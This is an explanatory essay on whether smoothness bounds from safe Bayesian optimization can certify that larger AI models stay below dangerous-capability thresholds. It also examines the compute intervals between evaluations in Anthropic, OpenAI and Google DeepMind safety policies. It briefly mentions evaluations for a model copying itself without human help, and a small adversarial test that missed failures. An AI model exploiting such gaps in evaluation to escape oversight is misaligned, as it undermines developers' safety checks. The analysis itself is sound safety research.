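# Whether dangerous AI capabilities vary smoothly enough for Lipschitz or Gaussian-process safety margins

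## How a smoothness bound certifies points that have not been tested

Bayesian optimization finds good settings for a system when each trial takes a lot of time or money and no known formula connects settings to results. It fits a statistical model to the trials made so far, which gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every untried setting, and uses both to pick the next trial. Its origins go back at least to 1964. Engineers now use it to tune robots and controllers, and *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's optimization service Vizier, which uses the method, has tuned parameters for more than 70 million problems.

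Safe Bayesian optimization is used when a bad trial could do harm. For example, a doctor looking for the best pattern of electrical stimulation for an injured spinal cord cannot try patterns at random, because some of them hurt the patient. Similarly, a robot with a badly tuned controller may crash. The method has to establish that a setting is safe before it is tried, using only results from other settings. If a tested setting gave a good result, and results change no faster than some bound, then settings close enough to it must be acceptable too.

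Developers of AI models face a similar problem. Some abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, could make a model unsafe to build or release without further safeguards. The surest way to find out whether a larger model has such an ability is to train it and test it, but by then the model exists. Developers would therefore like to infer what the next model can do from the models they have already tested. Some AI companies assume they can do this when they let computing power grow by a certain amount between rounds of tests. Whether safe Bayesian optimization can justify the inference depends on how regularly dangerous capabilities grow and on what anyone can know about that growth beforehand.

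A *capability curve* shows how a measured capability, such as the score on a test of hacking skill, varies with some input. The *input axis* is the quantity developers change as they move from tested to untested systems, such as compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The *danger threshold* is the score above which a system counts as unsafe to build or release without further safeguards. Compute grows by such large factors that the natural unit of distance along its axis is the order of magnitude, a factor of ten.

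### The Lipschitz condition

Suppose a developer has tested two models, the second with ten times the compute of the first, and they scored 14 and 17 on a 100-point test of dangerous capability. These scores don't rule out a score of 90 for a third model that is 1% larger than the second. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) calls the search for safe settings hopeless without some assumption about the unknown function. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about machines that learn by acting, stating that no policy can be certified safe without structural assumptions about the world it acts in.

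The usual assumption carries the name of the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. A function f is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that, for every pair of points x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′),

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the points. The number L, the Lipschitz constant, is an upper bound on how much the function can change per unit of distance. On a graph it is a speed limit for the curve: from any known point, draw one line rising with slope L and one falling with slope L, and the curve has to stay between them.

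The rising line is the one that matters for danger. If a tested model at x₀ has the score f(x₀), then a model at distance d beyond it can score at most f(x₀) + L·d. Every point at which this ceiling stays at or below the danger threshold T belongs to the *safe set*, the collection of points certified from the data so far and the assumed bound. The distance from the last tested point to the edge of the safe set is the *safety margin*:

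margin = (T − f(x₀)) / L.

Suppose the danger threshold is a score of 50. The largest model so far scored 17, and the developer trusts the test to within 3 points, so the model's true score is at most 20. Suppose also that the true score cannot rise by more than 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The margin is then (50 − 20)/15 = 2 orders of magnitude of compute. The developer can train a model with up to 100 times the compute and be sure, without testing it, that its true score will not exceed 50.

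If the true L is 60, the same calculation gives 30/60, or half an order of magnitude, which is a factor of about 3. The permitted factor is 10 to the power 30/L, so quadrupling L reduces it from 100 to the fourth root of 100. A developer who assumed L was 15 and used the whole margin could pass the danger threshold after a little more than a threefold increase in compute, with another thirtyfold increase still to come.

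The Lipschitz constant L depends on both what the test measures and how distance is defined. A score that rises 15 points with every tenfold increase in compute forms a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Against compute itself, the curve is steep at first and then flattens, because the gain between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations takes 9 × 10²⁴ additional operations and the next 15 points take ten times as many. Changing how the test is scored also changes L.

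### SafeOpt

Sui and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm, SafeOpt, which looks for the best setting and tries only settings it has certified. In their setting a *high* value is safe. The function might be a patient's comfort or the rating a viewer gives to a film, and a setting is safe when its value reaches a threshold h. For a test of dangerous capability it is the low score that is safe, so the signs in the following steps have to change, though the logic stays the same. SafeOpt proceeds like this:

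1. The user supplies a seed set, one or more settings already known to be safe. Without it the algorithm has nowhere to begin.
2. From the results so far, a Gaussian process (explained below) gives an interval for the function's value at each setting. The intervals are wide enough to hold all the true values with high probability. SafeOpt intersects each new interval with the earlier ones, so that the intervals can shrink and never grow.
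3. The algorithm enlarges the safe set. It takes a setting x that is already in the set, reads off the lower end of its interval, and subtracts L times the distance to an untested setting x′. If the result is still at least h, then x′ joins the set. Say that h is 50, that the lower end at some electrode position is 62, and that comfort changes by at most 4 points per millimetre. Every position within 3 millimetres is then safe.
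4. Within the safe set SafeOpt looks for two sorts of setting. Expanders are settings that would add new members to the safe set if their values turned out as high as their intervals allow. Maximizers are settings that could still prove to be the best. Among all of these the algorithm picks the one with the widest interval, the one it knows least about.
5. It tests that setting, updates the Gaussian process and returns to step 2.

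For danger scores, step 3 uses the upper end of the interval. An untested model counts as safe if the upper end at some certified model, plus L times the distance between the two models, is at most T.

Each new test sets a new margin. Suppose the developer above, with L = 15, faces a real curve that climbs only 5 points per order of magnitude. The first margin of 2 orders leads to a model that scores 30. The next margin is 20/15, or 1.33 orders, which leads to a model that scores 36.7, and the one after that scores 41.1. Each step covers a third of the remaining distance to the threshold. The scores approach 50 without crossing it, but the steps keep getting smaller and the tests more frequent.

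Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user can choose, every setting SafeOpt tries is safe, and that after a finite number of trials it comes as close as desired to the best setting reachable from the seed set. SafeOpt never reaches a safe region separated from the seed set by a dangerous one, because no chain of small certified steps leads there. The proof assumes that the seed settings are safe, that the measurement noise has a known bound, that the function obeys the L the user entered, and that the assumed bound on the function's complexity is correct.

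The experiments in the same paper fit these conditions closely. In one, Sui and colleagues drew 100 test functions at random from a Gaussian process and estimated L from the slopes of other functions drawn from the same process. In another, they used measurements of muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries. An ordinary optimizer without the safety rule soon picked harmful electrode configurations, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable set. They had fitted their statistical model to 351 stimulations with 126 different configurations, so the algorithm started with a reasonable estimate of how quickly responses vary between configurations. These experiments are good tests of whether the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but they show little about how to establish those assumptions in a new field.

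Safety does not require the statistics in step 2. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) proposes a variant that certifies points using only L and a bound E on the measurement error. In the version for danger scores, a measured score y certifies every model whose distance d from the tested model satisfies y + E + L·d ≤ T. The tested model's true score is at most y + E, and the score can rise by at most L·d between that model and the new one, so the new model's true score is at most T. The first worked margin above used this rule, with y = 17 and E = 3. If L and E are valid bounds, this guarantee is certain, whereas SafeOpt's holds only with high probability. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which safe point to try next. Examples from real machines show how engineers obtain L and E and what happens when they get them wrong.

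### Gaussian processes: a margin from a probability distribution

SafeOpt can also run without the Lipschitz constant L. Sui and colleagues point out that one can set L to infinity and certify a setting whenever its own confidence interval lies on the safe side of the threshold. Certification then depends entirely on the Gaussian process and its assumptions.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The "Regression" chapter of the standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), defines it as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. This means the function's values at any n input points follow an n-dimensional bell curve. The prior, which is set before any test, consists of an average value at every point and a *kernel*, the function that determines how strongly the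 values at two points are related. A test result rules out the functions that disagree with it, and the distribution over the remaining functions is the posterior. Its mean at an untested point is the best estimate there, and its standard deviation measures the uncertainty.

The most common kernel is the squared exponential,

k(x, x′) = σ² · exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²).

Here σ is the prior standard deviation, which measures how far the function typically is from its average. The length scale ℓ is roughly the distance along the input axis over which the value can change much. The function's values are nearly the same at points much closer together than ℓ, and nearly uncorrelated at points several length scales apart.

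The guarantee requires choosing β large enough that the interval "mean plus or minus β times the standard deviation" contains the true function everywhere. The right β depends on the function's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which measures how complex the function is relative to the chosen kernel. These functions can be pictured as sums of bumps, each with the shape of the kernel. The norm is small for a gentle function, which needs only a few low bumps, and large for one that swings rapidly. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) sets out an inequality showing that β can be an upper bound on the norm when the measurements contain no noise. Noise adds a further term. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) notes that most implementations fix β by hand, which weakens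 their guarantees.

A second worked example uses the same danger threshold of 50. The prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20, and the kernel is a squared exponential with a length scale of one order of magnitude of compute. The only test result is a score of exactly 20. At a distance of d orders of magnitude from the tested point, the posterior mean is 20·r and the posterior standard deviation is 20·√(1 − r²), where r = exp(−d²/2). These formulas give the following values.

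| Orders of magnitude beyond the tested model | Best estimate | Standard deviation | Upper bound with β = 2 | Upper bound with β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.25 | 19.4 | 4.9 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| 0.5 | 17.7 | 9.4 | 36.5 | 45.9 |
| 0.6 | 16.7 | 11.0 | 38.7 | 49.7 |
| 1 | 12.1 | 15.9 | 43.9 | 59.8 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 19.8 | 42.3 | 62.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 20.0 | 40.2 | 60.2 |

With β = 3, the upper bound reaches 50 at about 0.6 of an order of magnitude, a margin of a factor of 4 in compute. This is close to what the Lipschitz bound gave for L = 60, because a function whose norm is at most B under a squared-exponential kernel can never be steeper than B·σ/ℓ, which here is 3 × 20/1 = 60 points per order of magnitude. Assuming a kernel and a norm bound therefore also means assuming a Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*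 (Fiedler, 2023) covers this connection for kernels in general.

With β = 2, the upper bound rises to 44.7 at about 1.3 orders of magnitude, then falls and settles at 40. Because the bound never reaches 50, the safe set contains every larger model, even one with a billion times the compute, based on a single score of 20.

The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are at fault. Far from the tested model, the score of 20 has no effect on the estimate, which returns to the prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 20. The upper bound there is 0 + 2 × 20 = 40. The same limit holds everywhere if β = 2 is read as a bound B on the function's norm, because a function with norm at most B cannot exceed B·σ. The assumptions therefore ruled out a dangerous score before any testing, and the test result added nothing to the verdict. Lowering β from 3 to 2 looks like a modest change in caution, but it changes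 the margin from a factor of 4 to infinity.

### Past the edge of the data

The table's best estimate for a model with 1,000 times the compute is a score of 0.2, a hundredth of the smaller model's score. This is an implausible forecast. It arises because the prior mean is zero, and the estimate returns to the prior mean wherever there are no data nearby.

Testing more small models does little to widen the margin. If the example also included a score of 10 for a model with a tenth of the compute, the two scores would show a clear upward trend, from 10 to 20 in one order of magnitude. Yet the best estimate would rise barely above 20 before turning down, and the margin for β = 3 would grow only from 0.61 to 0.73 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 5 in compute. A Gaussian process with this kernel does not continue trends. Its predictions stay close to the data near tested points and return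 to the prior farther away.

Estimates are much more certain between two tests than beyond them. If the tests are one order of magnitude apart, the standard deviation is 3.5 points halfway between them, 7.8 points half an order of magnitude above the upper one, and 14.8 points a full order above it. Between the tests, results on both sides constrain the estimate, while beyond the upper test there are results on only one side. A developer who scales up is always extrapolating in this way, because the next model is larger than any already tested. Tests of smaller models fill in the curve below the frontier, where nobody has a decision to make.

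SafeOpt also works at the edge of its data whenever it enlarges the safe set, but it avoids trouble by taking steps that are small compared with the length scale, ℓ. *The Kernel Cookbook*, Duvenaud's guide to choosing kernels, gives the rule of thumb that a model with a squared-exponential kernel generally cannot extrapolate more than ℓ away from the data. A developer could stay within that distance by testing at every small increase in compute, but training a model with ten or a hundred times the compute of the last one would exceed it unless the length scale is very long.

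So the margin depends directly on ℓ. In the one-score example with β = 3, a length scale of half an order of magnitude cuts the permitted factor from 4 to 2, and a length scale of three orders raises it to about 67. Analysts usually fit ℓ to the data. Duvenaud observes that the smallest wiggle in a function usually determines the fitted length scale, even when the rest of the function is smooth. A rough patch among the tested models would therefore make the analyst more cautious everywhere, but the fit does not reflect a sudden gain just beyond those models.

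An analyst could replace the prior's average of zero with a rising straight line, which would extend the trend of 10 points per order of magnitude past the last test. The forecast for the next model would look more sensible and might well be more accurate. The margin would then depend on how steep the line is, how sure the analyst is of that steepness, and how far the true curve may bend away from the line. Past the last test, these are all again assumptions. Duvenaud makes the general point, without reference to AI, that the choice of kernel determines almost all of a Gaussian process's behaviour away from its data.

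### Four grades of regularity

In ordinary talk about AI progress, "smooth" covers several properties that differ in what they allow one to conclude.

The weakest is continuity. A continuous curve has no jumps, but it may climb as steeply as it likes. Consider the S-shaped logistic curve that rises from 0 to 100 with its midpoint at x₀,

f(x) = 100 / (1 + exp(−a·(x − x₀))).

The logistic curve 100/(1 + e^(−ax)) is continuous and infinitely differentiable for every value of a. With a = 100 and x measuring compute in orders of magnitude, the score rises from 10 to 90 while compute grows by 11%. For a developer whose models differ in compute by factors of ten, that is effectively a jump, so proof that a capability grows continuously would be of no use.

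Lipschitz continuity is a stronger condition, because a single finite L must bound the steepness of the whole curve. The logistic curve meets it, since its steepest slope is 25·a, or 2,500 points per order of magnitude for a = 100. Most curves that anyone would draw meet it too. For a finite list of models, every assignment of scores is Lipschitz continuous, because L can be set to the steepest slope between any two of them. Knowing only that some L exists therefore rules out very little.

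A Lipschitz constant L is usable if it leaves a margin at least as large as the step a developer wants to take. If the score is 30 points below the threshold and the developer plans a tenfold increase in compute, L must be no more than 30 points per order of magnitude. The constant of 2,500 leaves a margin of only 0.012 orders of magnitude, or an increase in compute of about 3%. The same constant can be usable for a developer who tests often but not for one who tests seldom, and for a given step, the largest usable L falls as the score approaches the threshold.

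The last grade is a usable constant that is known before the test it is meant to replace. Only this grade certifies anything. One can always measure how steep a finished curve was, and the answer may be reassuringly small, but it describes only past results. To cover the next model, the bound has to hold over a stretch of the input axis where there are no data yet, so it has to be derived from something other than the scores.

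Test scores alone can put a lower bound on L but not an upper bound, so they cannot show that a proposed constant is large enough. If two models half an order of magnitude apart differ by 20 points, then L is at least 40, and no later result can lower that bound. If the earlier logistic curve has a = 5 instead, then one and a half orders of magnitude before its midpoint the score is below 0.1 and the slope is about 0.3 points per order. An analyst who had tested every model up to that point and used the steepest slope so far would report a very small L, despite having plenty of data, but the curve would later reach a slope of 125. Wenzel and colleagues describe the same problem for the RKHS norm, which a finite set of measurements can only underestimate without further assumptions. Their method gets past this by assuming that the function is smoother than the kernel requires and by sampling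 it ever more densely across its whole domain. A developer cannot sample the whole domain, because it includes models that have not been built.

Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating a Lipschitz constant is also circular when unsafe samples are unacceptable. Statistical methods for estimating the constant need samples of the function, but collecting those samples safely requires already knowing the bound.

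*Bayesian Optimization on the Equilibrium Manifold* (2026) describes a partial solution for cases where there may be too little prior knowledge to derive a Lipschitz constant directly. If we assume that the function is a draw from a particular Gaussian process, the kernel implies a constant that holds with a stated probability. How reliable that probability is depends on how well the kernel was chosen.

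Forecasts can be accurate without providing a bound. A forecaster who fits a line to past scores may come within a few points of the next one nine times out of ten, which is excellent for planning a budget. A safety margin also has to cover the tenth case, and no one can tell from a record of good forecasts how large that error will be. Conversely, a bound can be valid and predict almost nothing. A developer who knows only that L is at most 15 cannot say whether the next model will score 5 or 35, but can say that a tenfold increase in compute from a score of 20 will not take it past 50.

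## Tuning a flying robot: where the bound comes from and how it fails

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) became the first to use SafeOpt on a real robot, a small helicopter with four propellers called a quadrotor. They tuned two controller gains, which set how strongly the quadrotor reacts to position errors and to its own speed. Its task was to move to a point one metre away. The search covered 10,000 combinations, with each gain between −0.6 and 0.1, and deliberately included positive gains that were certain to cause a crash. With the starting gains, both −0.4, the quadrotor was stable but flew badly.

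Each test was a five-second flight, and a formula turned the position error, speed, tilt and control effort into one performance score. A setting counted as safe if it did not perform much worse than the starting controller. The threshold had to be below the starting controller's own score, because the search could not have begun with a margin of zero. In 30 flights the algorithm found gains that moved the quadrotor quickly and smoothly, and no flight scored below the threshold. An ordinary Bayesian optimizer would have begun with both gains at 0.1, where its uncertainty was greatest, and those gains make the quadrotor unstable.

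This version of SafeOpt replaced the Lipschitz constant L, which the researchers regarded as one more number to tune, with the Gaussian process's confidence interval, with β set to 2. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) adds that a wrong L leads to either excessive caution or unsafe tests, and that a kernel is easier to choose. The kernel's standard deviation σ and length scale ℓ still implied a limit on steepness. The team fixed both before the first flight and did not update them as data came in, because a kernel fitted during a search can give intervals that do not contain the true function.

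The team had good grounds for their choice, because control theory had led them to expect a score that varies roughly as a quadratic function of the gains. The function they recovered was similar. They had no model of the manufacturer's on-board controller, so they still had to guess the length scale. They chose 0.05 because they thought a change of 0.05 to 0.1 in a gain could make performance very different. Such a cautious guess requires many small steps, which was practical because a flight took five seconds and a laptop needed less than a second to pick the next one. If the guess was wrong, they could lose a drone. A company training its next large model gets very few full-scale trials, and each takes far longer than a flight.

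The 2016 paper also reports a serious crash. Berkenkamp and colleagues were tuning a more sophisticated controller and again defined safety by performance, measured by how closely the quadrotor followed its target. The algorithm expanded the safe set towards increasingly aggressive settings, which followed the target well but amplified measurement noise. After the crash, the researchers stopped the experiment and added a second constraint, a limit of 0.5 radians per second on how fast the machine could rotate. With that limit, the search ended before it reached the dangerous settings. The performance score had stayed acceptable while the flying became dangerous. It had not changed too abruptly for the kernel, and even a perfect smoothness bound on it would have certified the settings that caused the crash. A developer who bounds a benchmark score could make the same mistake if the benchmark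 measures the danger badly.

### A guarantee that depends on an unknown norm

Thirty flights without a violation show that the settings were cautious enough for that machine. They do not show that the mathematical guarantee applied, because the guarantee requires a particular β. Fiedler and colleagues give the version that analyses of SafeOpt use most often:

β = ‖f‖ + R · √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

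Here R measures the size of the noise, δ is the failure probability the user will accept, and γ is the largest amount of information that the tests so far could have provided about the function. A user can calculate or bound all of these from the test equipment, the kernel and the number of tests. The first term, ‖f‖, is the RKHS norm of the unknown function, and it depends on the function's values everywhere, including where nobody has tested it. If the norm is 10, β must be more than 10 however many tests there are.

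As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every implementation of SafeOpt before theirs replaced this formula with a rule of thumb. They list papers, including the quadrotor work, that set β to 2, 3 or 4. Such a choice voids the guarantee. A user also can't find a good β by trial and error, because each error is an accident in the problems SafeOpt is meant for.

To test whether this matters in practice, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and took 10,000 sets of noisy measurements of each. With β = 2, the true function left its confidence interval at some point in 27% of cases on average. The measurements covered inputs from 0 to 1, but the check ran from −2 to 2, so three quarters of the checked range had no measurements.

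They then ran the search itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 tests per run. The algorithms they compared included their own, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), the variant described earlier that certifies points using only L and a bound on the measurement error.

| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with a safety violation, average | Runs with a safety violation, worst function |
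|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% |
| β from a formula, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% |
| β from a formula, norm assumed to be 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% |
| β from a formula, norm assumed to be 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% |

The last column matters more than the average because someone tuning a real system has one fixed function and cannot tell whether it resembles the average function or the worst. Users also can't simply assume a huge norm, since doubling the correct value in the table stopped the search from starting in two thirds of runs. Fiedler and colleagues add that nobody knows what a cautious value would be, because no one has found a way to turn ordinary engineering knowledge into a bound on the norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, published in January 2025, makes the same point.

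LoSBO did best on every measure in the table, but its L was calculated from the test functions themselves. The experimenters had made these functions, so they could evaluate each one on a fine grid, take the steepest slope and add 10%. The result shows that a valid L is enough for safety and need not prevent progress, but a user would still have to find a way to obtain one.

Engineers can sometimes derive the bound L from physics before running any tests. A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v stops after v²/(2a) metres, so its stopping distance grows by v/a metres for each additional metre per second of speed. If the brakes achieve at least 8 metres per second squared and the car never exceeds 30 metres per second, L is at most 30/8, or 3.75. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends LoSBO to several safety constraints at once, each with its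 own constant. Newer methods still assume a known L. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) does so for both the reward and the safety function.

### Why tests alone cannot supply the bound

A short proof shows that a developer without a theory of capabilities cannot learn L from any finite number of test results.

Test results alone cannot establish a Lipschitz constant L, because some function always fits them all and violates L. Suppose the results at points x₁ to xₙ agree with a function f that has a finite Lipschitz constant. We can add to f a triangular spike of height H, centred on an untested point z, that falls to zero at a distance w on either side. If w is smaller than the distance from z to the nearest test, the spike is zero at every tested point, so the new function fits the results as well as f did. The spike's sides have slope H/w, so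 a small enough w makes the new function steeper than L allows. Rounding the corners makes the spike smooth without making it less steep. More tests don't solve the problem, because a narrower spike still fits between them.

*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states the same limit in statistical terms. Unless someone has sampled every possible input, the data can support only a lower confidence bound, which the true constant probably exceeds.

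A model with ten times the compute can usually still do what the smaller one could, so one might object that capabilities do not spike. If we assume that the curve never falls, the argument no longer works between tests, because when two models score 17 and 20, every model between them must score between 17 and 20. The assumption doesn't help past the last test, where the spike can be replaced with a ramp that climbs by H over a distance w and stays up. Suppose a developer's largest model scores 20 and the danger threshold is 50. A ramp that starts just past that model and climbs 40 points over 0.1 orders of magnitude of compute has a slope of 400 points per order. The score would pass the threshold before compute had grown by 26%, and every existing test result would be the same.

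The proof shows that test results alone cannot rule out such a ramp, though it does not show that one is likely. Ruling one out requires another reason, which could be a very good one, such as a physical law.

Choosing a kernel is one way to add that premise, but some uncertainty still remains outside the tested region. In *Transductive Active Learning*, Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024) split the uncertainty at a point into a part that further sampling can remove and a part that would remain even if the function were known perfectly at every point open to sampling. The second part is zero at points open to sampling and typically positive elsewhere. For a developer, the points open to sampling are the models already built.

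### Methods that estimate the bound from data

Several recent methods do estimate the norm or the constant. Each avoids the spike argument by adding an assumption, so the method can be trusted on a new problem only if that assumption holds there.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate the RKHS norm while the search is running. Their algorithm generates many random functions that fit the results so far, up to noise, and vary freely elsewhere. It calculates each function's norm and uses one of the largest as its bound. As results accumulate, the random functions vary less and the bound tightens. They prove that the bound exceeds the true norm with high probability, and they used the algorithm to tune a real pendulum that balances upright. The proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution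 as the norms of the random functions, which are sums of kernel bumps whose heights stay within a range the user sets. A true function with a tall, narrow spike could have a far larger norm than any of the random functions, but the assumption excludes this case.

Wenzel and colleagues sample a function at more and more points and record the norm of the simplest function that passes through them. This norm rises as points are added, and if the sampled function is smooth enough, it levels off predictably, so they fit a curve to the rise and estimate its limit. The method needs noise-free measurements and the freedom to sample safely. It suits a function computed by software, such as the output of a slow control program that engineers want to replace with a fast approximation, but it would not suit a function whose high values are dangerous.

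*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a way to estimate the Lipschitz constant, L, using extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs. The analyst draws a batch of pairs of points from an existing data set, records the steepest slope in the batch, and repeats this many times. The analyst then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit, to these maxima and uses that limit as the estimate of L. The method needs data from the region of interest before the safe search begins, and it assumes that the steepest slopes follow that distribution. If all the pairs come from below the point where a curve turns upward, the maxima don't include the steeper slopes beyond it.

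Applying the worst-case constant everywhere can make the permitted steps too small to be useful, so some methods estimate smoothness locally. Tokmak and colleagues compute separate norms for small regions around the tested points, which lets the search move faster where the function changes slowly. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) recomputes local constants at every control step from the system's equations of motion. It leaves global constants, which would give stronger guarantees, to future work.

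The S-shaped curve from the previous section, with a = 5, shows how much the choice between a global and a local constant matters. At the early point examined there, where the score is still close to zero, the global constant of 125 gives a cautious but safe margin of 0.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 2.5 in compute, to a threshold of 50. The local constant of 0.3 gives a margin of well over 100 orders of magnitude, but the curve reaches the threshold after only 1.5.

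Local estimates can still work on a robot because it takes small steps and measures again after each one. But a local constant is valid for a step only if the slope cannot change much during that step. That requires a bound on how fast the slope changes, and the spike argument applies to that bound too.

### Small changes to a model's weights

In one part of AI, a Lipschitz bound can come from something other than test scores. A neural network is a known mathematical function of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so one can in principle calculate how much its behaviour can change when the weights move by a given distance. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) uses such a bound to decide which updates a self-modifying system may accept.

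The rule applies the same margin formula to the distance between networks' weights. If a network passes a safety test by a margin m, and its behaviour changes by at most L per unit of distance in weight space, every network within a ball of radius m/L around it is also safe. A computer can check whether a network is inside the ball in a fraction of a millisecond. When an update would leave the ball, the system runs the full safety test on the new network and, if it passes, draws a new ball around it.

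Scrivens proved values of L for small networks that steer simulated robots, with between 84 and 17,408 parameters. Every network sampled from inside the certified balls was safe. The proved constants were much larger than constants estimated from random changes to the weights, and the gap widened with network size. For the smallest network, the proved constant was 54 and the estimate 7.6. For the largest, they were 6,533 and 8.5, so the certified ball was nearly 800 times smaller than the estimated one. The proved constants may be far more pessimistic than necessary, but anyone relying on the proof has to use them.

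Scrivens also applied the rule to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. Here the constants were estimates multiplied by a safety factor of five, because nobody knows how to calculate useful proven bounds for a network this large. Scrivens fine-tuned about 1.3 million added weights over 200 steps. The distance check alone was enough to approve 158 steps. The other 42 triggered the safety test, a set of ten adversarial prompts, and the model passed each time.

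The model failed a stricter test of 50 prompts on 20 of 49 occasions and did not pass it at the end of the run. The distance check approved about the same share of steps as it had with the ten-prompt test, which Scrivens takes as evidence that the mechanism works with any safety test. But a ball around a model is only as reliable as the test that model passed, and the ten-prompt test had missed many failures.

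Even a proved constant for a large model would be of little use for bounding the next generation. The new model usually starts from fresh random weights and often has a different number of them. If the number differs, the distance between the two models is undefined. Where the distance is defined, it soon becomes too large for the bound to be useful. In the first Qwen run, the estimated constant was 90.59 and the weights moved 2.583 units in total. If the run is treated as a single step, the bound permits a change of 234 (90.59 × 2.583). The margin was 1, so the bound could not certify even this short fine-tuning run.

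The run got that far by stopping to test the model 42 times. A developer could try the same with a full training run, starting from the random initial network, which can do nothing dangerous, and testing again at the edge of each ball. The intervals between tests would be set by a constant that nobody can yet prove for a model of that size. Companies that test at intervals measure them mainly in compute.

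## Evaluation intervals in AI company safety policies

Since 2023, AI developers have published policies on how they test models for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, lists twelve companies with such a policy. Three of the earliest policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had a rule that if a test found no dangerous capability, the company could increase compute by a set factor before it had to test again. This is much like a step of SafeOpt. The factor is a safety margin, although none of the companies derived it from a bound on how steeply capabilities can rise.

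The factor applies to *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new technique achieves with 10²⁵ operations what the old one needed 3 × 10²⁵ to achieve, effective compute triples for the same number of operations. Anthropic proposed to measure effective compute by tracking capabilities, for example through the loss on a test set, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Some proposals would limit this loss directly. Google DeepMind used scaling laws, formulas fitted to earlier training runs, to combine model size, data, compute and algorithmic progress into one number. Both measures are based on general performance, so equal steps in effective compute should bring roughly equal general progress, but not necessarily equal progress in a particular skill such as hacking.

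### The original rules

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sorted models into safety levels, with stricter precautions at higher levels. The company promised to pause training before a model's capabilities outgrew its security measures. It put its own models at level 2. One way for a model to reach level 3 was to succeed at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could survive and copy itself without human help.

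Anthropic saw that it might overshoot a level by accident, because companies train models in discrete sizes and thorough tests take time. It therefore decided to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. It also aimed to design the tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the real threshold, and it called this factor of 6 a safety buffer. Suppose the tests would first give a warning at 1 unit of effective compute, so the danger begins at 6 units. In the worst case, the company tests a model just below 1 unit, gets no warning, and tests again just below 4. The second test gives the warning with a factor of 1.5 left before the threshold, so training can continue while the tests run.

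Anthropic would also test every three months, because a finished model can improve without new pretraining. Better prompts, tools and fine-tuning, together called *elicitation*, bring out abilities that earlier tests missed.

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, OpenAI committed to testing as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. OpenAI set no numerical buffer, but planned to forecast risks to allow time to prepare safeguards.

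The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set the interval at a factor of 6 in effective compute, or three months of progress in fine-tuning. The company planned to design "early warning evaluations" that it was confident a model would pass at least one interval before reaching a danger threshold, which it called a Critical Capability Level. With a buffer of only that length, a model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test would be just short of the threshold at the next, leaving no margin for the time testing takes.

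### The slope implied by a buffer

A buffer is a distance along the input axis, but a test produces a score, and it takes a slope to convert one into the other. Suppose the warning level is a score of 20 and the danger threshold a score of 50. A factor of 6 is 0.78 orders of magnitude, so a company that relies on this buffer assumes that the score rises by at most

(50 − 20) / 0.78 ≈ 38.5 points

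for every tenfold increase in effective compute. This is the earlier margin formula solved for the Lipschitz constant L. Strictly speaking, the buffer needs a little less than a Lipschitz bound. The curve may be steeper than 38.5 in places, provided that it takes at least 0.78 orders of magnitude to get from 20 to 50.

The same two scores determine how fast a model's score can rise under each testing schedule. A model that scores just under 20 at one test must score under 50 at the next, so its score can rise by at most about 30 points between tests.

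| Company | Compute between tests | Stated buffer | Steepest average climb, in points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2023) | 2× | none | 100 |
| Anthropic (2023) | 4× | 6× | 50 |
| Google DeepMind (2024) | 6× | 6× | 38.5 |

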